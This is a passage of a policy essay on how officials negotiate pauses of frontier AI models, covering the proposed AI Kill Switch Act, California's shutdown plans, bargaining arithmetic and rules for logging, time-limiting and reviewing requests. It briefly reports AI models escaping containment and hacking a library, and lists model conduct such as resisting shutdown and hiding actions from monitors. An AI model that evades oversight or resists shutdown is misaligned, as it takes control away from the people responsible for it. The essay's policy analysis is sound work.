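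Many people who run open models are also outside the government's reach. During the July incident, Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese model running on its own machines, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). An order against American developers would not have stopped Hugging Face from using that model, and it would not stop an attacker from using a similar one.

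Foreign competition also weakens the threat, because officials may hesitate to halt an American model if they think a Chinese one will replace it. Nuclear plant operators benefit from officials' similar doubts about closing many reactors at once. The risk of foreign replacement is a much weaker argument against a five-day restriction on one model than against a long halt of the whole industry, since customers can switch to another American company, as Anthropic's customers could in June.

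Competition at home may be the bigger obstacle. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic warns in its revised policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, this "could result in a world that is less safe." The argument suits a company that would rather not pause, but that doesn't make it wrong.

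The bargaining model shows how much this could matter. If customers leave gradually, in proportion to the length of an interruption, the company still agrees at a *q* of about 0.28. But suppose that many leave for good at the first interruption, costing the company $600 million whether it lasts five days or 18. The company then agrees only if

300 + 600 ≤ (1,080 + 600)*q*, or *q* ≥ 0.54, approximately.

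A developer that puts *q* at 0.5 after seeing a rival halted would now refuse. If officials asked all the leading developers for the same five days, customers would have few alternatives, and the threshold would fall back towards 0.28. Some companies might welcome such a request. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate the pace of development "across labs and across countries."

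## Rules for keeping negotiated AI pauses open to scrutiny

Congress and California are considering a power to shut down dangerous AI models, but neither has enacted one. The main federal bill details what follows a formal order, but it has no rules for the calls and letters that would usually come first, when officials and large developers would probably settle most disputes.

### What the proposals cover

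Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23, 2026. The bill would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to stop running a model, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts or shut the model down. The Secretary would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The bill covers models that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop, and companies that earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year.

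Under the bill, officials could issue an order only after a "covered incident" had occurred outside structured testing. These incidents include unintended conduct by a model that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. They also include cases where a model interferes with a lawful shutdown instruction, hides a capability or action from a monitoring system, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

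The power is narrower than its sponsors describe. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes an order against a system that "can cause catastrophic harm," but the bill's text requires an incident first. Officials would have had trouble showing one for Fable in June, when they were worried about what people might do with the model. The Hugging Face intrusion might not have counted either, because it began in a test of a model OpenAI had not released, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. Officials could reply that the models were no longer in a test once they had escaped. Lieu's copy of the bill is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI disclosed its role, so the sponsors probably didn't write the definition with that incident in mind.

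A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider an order within 48 hours, but it would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also petition the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, after a hearing, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

The larger fine may not deter the biggest companies. In the earlier invented example, a model earned $60 million a day, so a company that kept it running would still have $40 million a day left after paying the maximum fine. To stop the company, the government would need a court injunction, which the bill lets the Attorney General seek.

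After an order, the Secretary must report to Congress on the incident, the company and each action ordered. The bill sets no deadline for that report, no time limit on the order and no terms for lifting it. It also has no rule on requests, so if a CISA official telephoned a developer and the developer agreed to restrict a model, nobody would have to tell Congress. Outsiders would struggle to find out, because the bill exempts nonpublic information that companies submit under it from federal and state freedom of information laws.

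Officials have a reason to prefer requests when duties apply only to orders, and the FDA once resisted a formal recall power partly for this reason. An official who wants to avoid a report to Congress and a case in the D.C. Circuit could likewise try to negotiate a pause by telephone. Officials could also use the Commerce Department's export powers again, since the bill doesn't change those powers.

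In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair on November 18, wants it passed before this Congress ends.

California has so far only sought recommendations. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 18, gave a state agency until November 16 to advise on changes to the state's AI laws. One question was whether to require a "kill switch" for leading models, with independent organizations regularly checking that it works. The executive order creates no shutdown power and does not cover shutdown orders or requests. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) note in *AI Kill Switches* that refineries and chemical plants already have emergency shutdown systems.

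The agency consulted four outside experts, and Newsom released its recommendations on November 18. Under the plan described in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set safety standards and require independent testing. It could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

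All this needs legislation. Lawmakers can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story in Lost Coast Outpost. It describes the shutdown power as meant for cases where a company refuses to contain a dangerous system itself. A request would therefore usually come first, as under section 423, but the state's summary of the plan doesn't propose recording requests. The plan would require companies to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. California's current AI safety law exempts those reports from public records requests, according to a legislative summary published by the law firm Sidley.

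Congress could still limit what California does. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan bill, would stop states from adding new duties on audits and incident reporting. According to a summary released on November 19, a revised version would let stricter state laws stand.

Klaassen and Frazier (2026) argue in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off, and when that would be justified. The AI Kill Switch Act settles who may issue its formal orders. But Commerce Secretary Lutnick called OpenAI's chief executive in June, and the White House made the September request about British testers.

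The other two criticisms are stronger. "Proportionate" action under the bill could mean suspending one account or shutting down a model for everyone. The definition of a lost goal is also very broad, since a model could meet it by changing its own operating rules without permission, even if no harm followed. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* finds a similar gap in California's "emergency" and in the "serious and immediate danger" of the SAFE AI Act, a federal proposal that three House members outlined on November 19. Officials can't tell from either phrase what evidence would be enough.

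Vague legal wording matters more in a negotiation than in court, where a judge can reject an official's reading of the law. A developer negotiating a pause has to guess whether a judge would reject it.

### Recording and publishing requests

The simplest rule would require officials to log, within a day, every request they make to delay, restrict or withdraw a model. Each entry would record what they asked for, their evidence, whether anyone mentioned an order, and how the company responded. The relevant committees of Congress could read the log in confidence. It would have to cover the whole executive branch, because a log kept only by Homeland Security would have included none of the known requests in 2026.

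A log of pause requests would let Congress count refusals, the first step in telling whether companies fear the halt power or ignore it. The nearest precedent is the FDA's annual report on its recall power, which counts formal letters but omits telephone calls. An AI log would be easier to keep than a full list of food recall requests, since officials deal with only a few leading developers. Congress could get much of the benefit by amending the AI Kill Switch Act so that its reporting duty covers requests as well as orders.

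The main drawback of a log is that people may speak less frankly, or officials may hint instead of asking. An official who mentions only that "colleagues are worried" about a model might not log the conversation. Letting companies add their own entries would help, although a company that fears the official may stay quiet. Critics who worry about capture and those who worry about coercion would both support a log. Ayres and Braithwaite might accept one too, since they wanted an outside group to see everything the regulator sees.

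The public would learn nothing from a secret log, but publishing an entry immediately could point attackers to an unfixed flaw. Delaying publication by a fixed period of, say, 90 days would give the developer time to fix it. The NRC published its 2002 letter to Davis-Besse promptly, but nobody could have used the hole in that reactor's lid to attack other plants.

Delaying publication can also make a company more willing to agree. Suppose restricting some features for ten days costs a developer $150 million, and an ordered halt would cost $1,080 million, as before. With *q* at 0.2, refusing has an expected cost of $216 million. The table shows what happens if news of the restriction also drives away customers.

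| When the public learns of the restriction | Lost customers | Total cost of agreeing | Does the company agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | None | $150 million | Yes |
| Immediately | $100 million | $250 million | No |
| After 90 days, with the flaw fixed | $20 million | $170 million | Yes |

These invented figures are for a case where a refusal stays secret. If refusals also appear in the published log, refusing hurts the company more, so it has more reason to agree.

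Publication should be automatic, unlike the company-by-company notices that section 6(b) requires of the CPSC. Some flaws will take longer than 90 days to fix, so officials would need a way to withhold technical details, though not the fact that they made a request. Defenders of quiet enforcement would probably still prefer no publication, because a company may not want customers to learn, even months later, that it complied.

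### Time limits

A pause can outlast the reason for it. The June controls on Anthropic applied "until further notice," and companies have even less protection under an informal agreement, because there is no document to challenge. One remedy is for every negotiated pause to expire after a set period unless officials renew it and give their reasons in writing.

The Energy Department's order to keep the Campbell coal plant open had an expiry date of this kind, but the department kept renewing it. An expiry date does little to limit an order if renewal becomes routine. Requiring new evidence each time, or the signature of a more senior official, would make renewal harder.

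Expiry also creates a safety risk. A developer might stall until the deadline, or a dangerous model could return because an official was too busy to act. Noah and Brito, who worry about officials avoiding legal limits, would have good reason to support an expiry rule. Anyone worried about regulatory capture should be more cautious, because the company would benefit if officials did nothing.

Officials therefore also need a deadline. If a developer refuses a request or offers only a partial fix, officials could have three days to issue an order or record why they will not. At Davis-Besse, the NRC had a draft order ready, settled for less, and took a year to write down its reasons. The deadline should run from the time officials make the request, unlike the FDA's 24-hour deadline for starting a mandatory recall, so that they can't postpone it by continuing to study the problem.

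This rule would appeal most to people who think unused powers decay, because it makes officials decide. It could also push officials into issuing weak orders that lose in court, which would lower *q* for the next dispute. A recorded admission that the evidence is thin would also lower *q* if the developer saw it, so the explanation should stay confidential until the log entry is published. The deadline would also make the first call more threatening, since the developer would know that an order might follow within days.

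The developer also needs to know what would end the pause. In June, Anthropic had to promise much more than a fix for the bypass. Italy's regulator handled this better in 2023 by publishing its conditions for ChatGPT's return.

Some terms of a pause could be set before any dispute. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proposes that developers announce how they will test for dangerous capabilities, which results would call for a stronger response, and what security measures they would then take. A paused model could return once those measures were in place.

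Published terms would make it harder for officials to add unrelated demands later, which was Noah's complaint about the FDA. They also suit tit for tat, because the regulator would know when to forgive. But a developer might train its model to pass the published test while the danger remained. Another drawback, suggested by Wu's defense of threats, is that officials facing a new technology may need to change their minds. If nobody yet understands why a model evaded its controls, the first terms may have to be a list of things to find out.

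### Checks from outside

Logs and deadlines cannot solve the problem of secret evidence. In June, Anthropic complained that officials had described their evidence only verbally. A confidential reviewer with a security clearance could read the evidence within a few days and tell the developer and Congress whether it supports the request.

When the FDA holds hearings on food orders, it already uses a presiding officer who had no earlier part in the case. California's AI safety law offers a precedent for confidentiality. Under the copy of the law published by Counsel Stack, only state personnel with a specific need to know may see companies' reports on their internal use of leading models.

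A reviewer's independence is harder to arrange. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, Lost Coast Outpost reports. California's advisers therefore suggest that the state consider assigning auditors itself. A reviewer of official requests would also need protection from officials, such as a fixed term and a budget that the requesting agency doesn't control.

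A reviewer would add a few days to the process and create another place where secrets could leak. Defenders of negotiation would probably find this check the easiest to accept, because the talks stay private. People worried about regulatory capture may prefer to include a public-interest group in the negotiations, as Ayres and Braithwaite proposed, since a single reviewer who sees the same few companies every month could start to sympathize with them.

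Rules on officials' contacts and later jobs address that risk more directly. Officials could record their meetings with developers, including calls about rivals. Such a record would have included Amazon's warning about Fable in June. Keeping these records takes little work, although it may discourage companies from passing on useful warnings.

A ban on officials taking a job with a developer soon after negotiating with it is harder to justify. Makkai and Braithwaite's findings on inspectors give it little support. A ban would also make it harder to recruit people who understand the models, which would leave officials more dependent on companies for information. California has started with the auditors, passing a law that sets independence standards for them. The November recommendations would let the state revoke their licenses.

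A final possible rule is quick court review of requests that work as orders. Companies usually can't challenge such requests now, but Congress could let a judge use the factors from *NRA v. Vullo* to decide within days whether officials had backed a request with a threat. If so, the officials would have to issue a formal order or withdraw the request.

Ordinary lawsuits are too slow to review a short negotiated pause. In Anthropic's case against the Pentagon in California, a judge temporarily blocked the government's actions in March 2026 but did not rule on the merits until August, according to Techdirt. The August ruling found that Anthropic had been entitled to a chance to respond before the government acted. A ten-day pause would have ended months before that ruling. The review of emergency orders by an NRC presiding officer is a better model, though it also applies only to formal orders.

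Court review is the rule that legal critics of informal pressure most want. It is also the one that defenders of persuasion have most reason to oppose, because officials who expect a lawsuit after every call may skip the call and send an order. Court review could also help industry more than the public, because companies would gain another way to resist while people who want a stricter measure would still have little chance in court. A developer that fears the officials may not sue at all, so Congress could let affected customers sue, as one of Anthropic's customers did over the June order.

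### A ten-day restriction with and without the rules

Suppose federal testers find that users can get a hosted model to write attacks on hospital software. An official asks the developer to turn off the model's ability to run code for ten days while hospitals install a fix, and mentions that an order is possible. The developer agrees the same day.

| Day | Who | What they would know without the rules | What they would know with the rules |
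|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Congress | Nothing, unless someone calls a member | The request, the evidence and the mention of an order, all in confidence |
| 1 | Rivals | A feature is missing | The same, plus a private warning if their models may share the flaw |
| 1 | Public | A feature is missing | The same |
| 10 | Congress | Possibly a rumor | The reviewer's opinion, and the reasons for any renewal |
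| 10 | Rivals | Whether the feature is back | Also, if officials renew the pause, that it exists and what would end it |
| 10 | Public | Whether the feature is back | The same as rivals |
| 90 | Congress | Whatever reporters have found | The full record, including whether the fix worked |
| 90 | Rivals | Rumors about what the developer conceded | What officials asked for and accepted |
| 90 | Public | Perhaps still that there was a technical fault | The request, the threat, the response and the reviewer's opinion, without technical details |

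The rules give the public no extra information on day 1, because an announcement could help attackers before the hospitals are ready. Officials would have to warn the hospitals privately. By day 90, the rules would also help rival developers, who could point to the earlier terms and ask for the same if they faced a similar request.

The rules would matter more if the developer refused. Without them, officials could drop the matter, and people outside the talks might never learn that the model was still available with the flaw. The rules would ensure that Congress saw the refusal by Tuesday, and officials would have until Thursday to issue an order or explain why not. Under the AI Kill Switch Act as introduced, they might explain that no covered incident had occurred, because the testers had found the flaw before anyone used it. Congress would then know that officials had threatened an order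 that the law gave them no power to issue.
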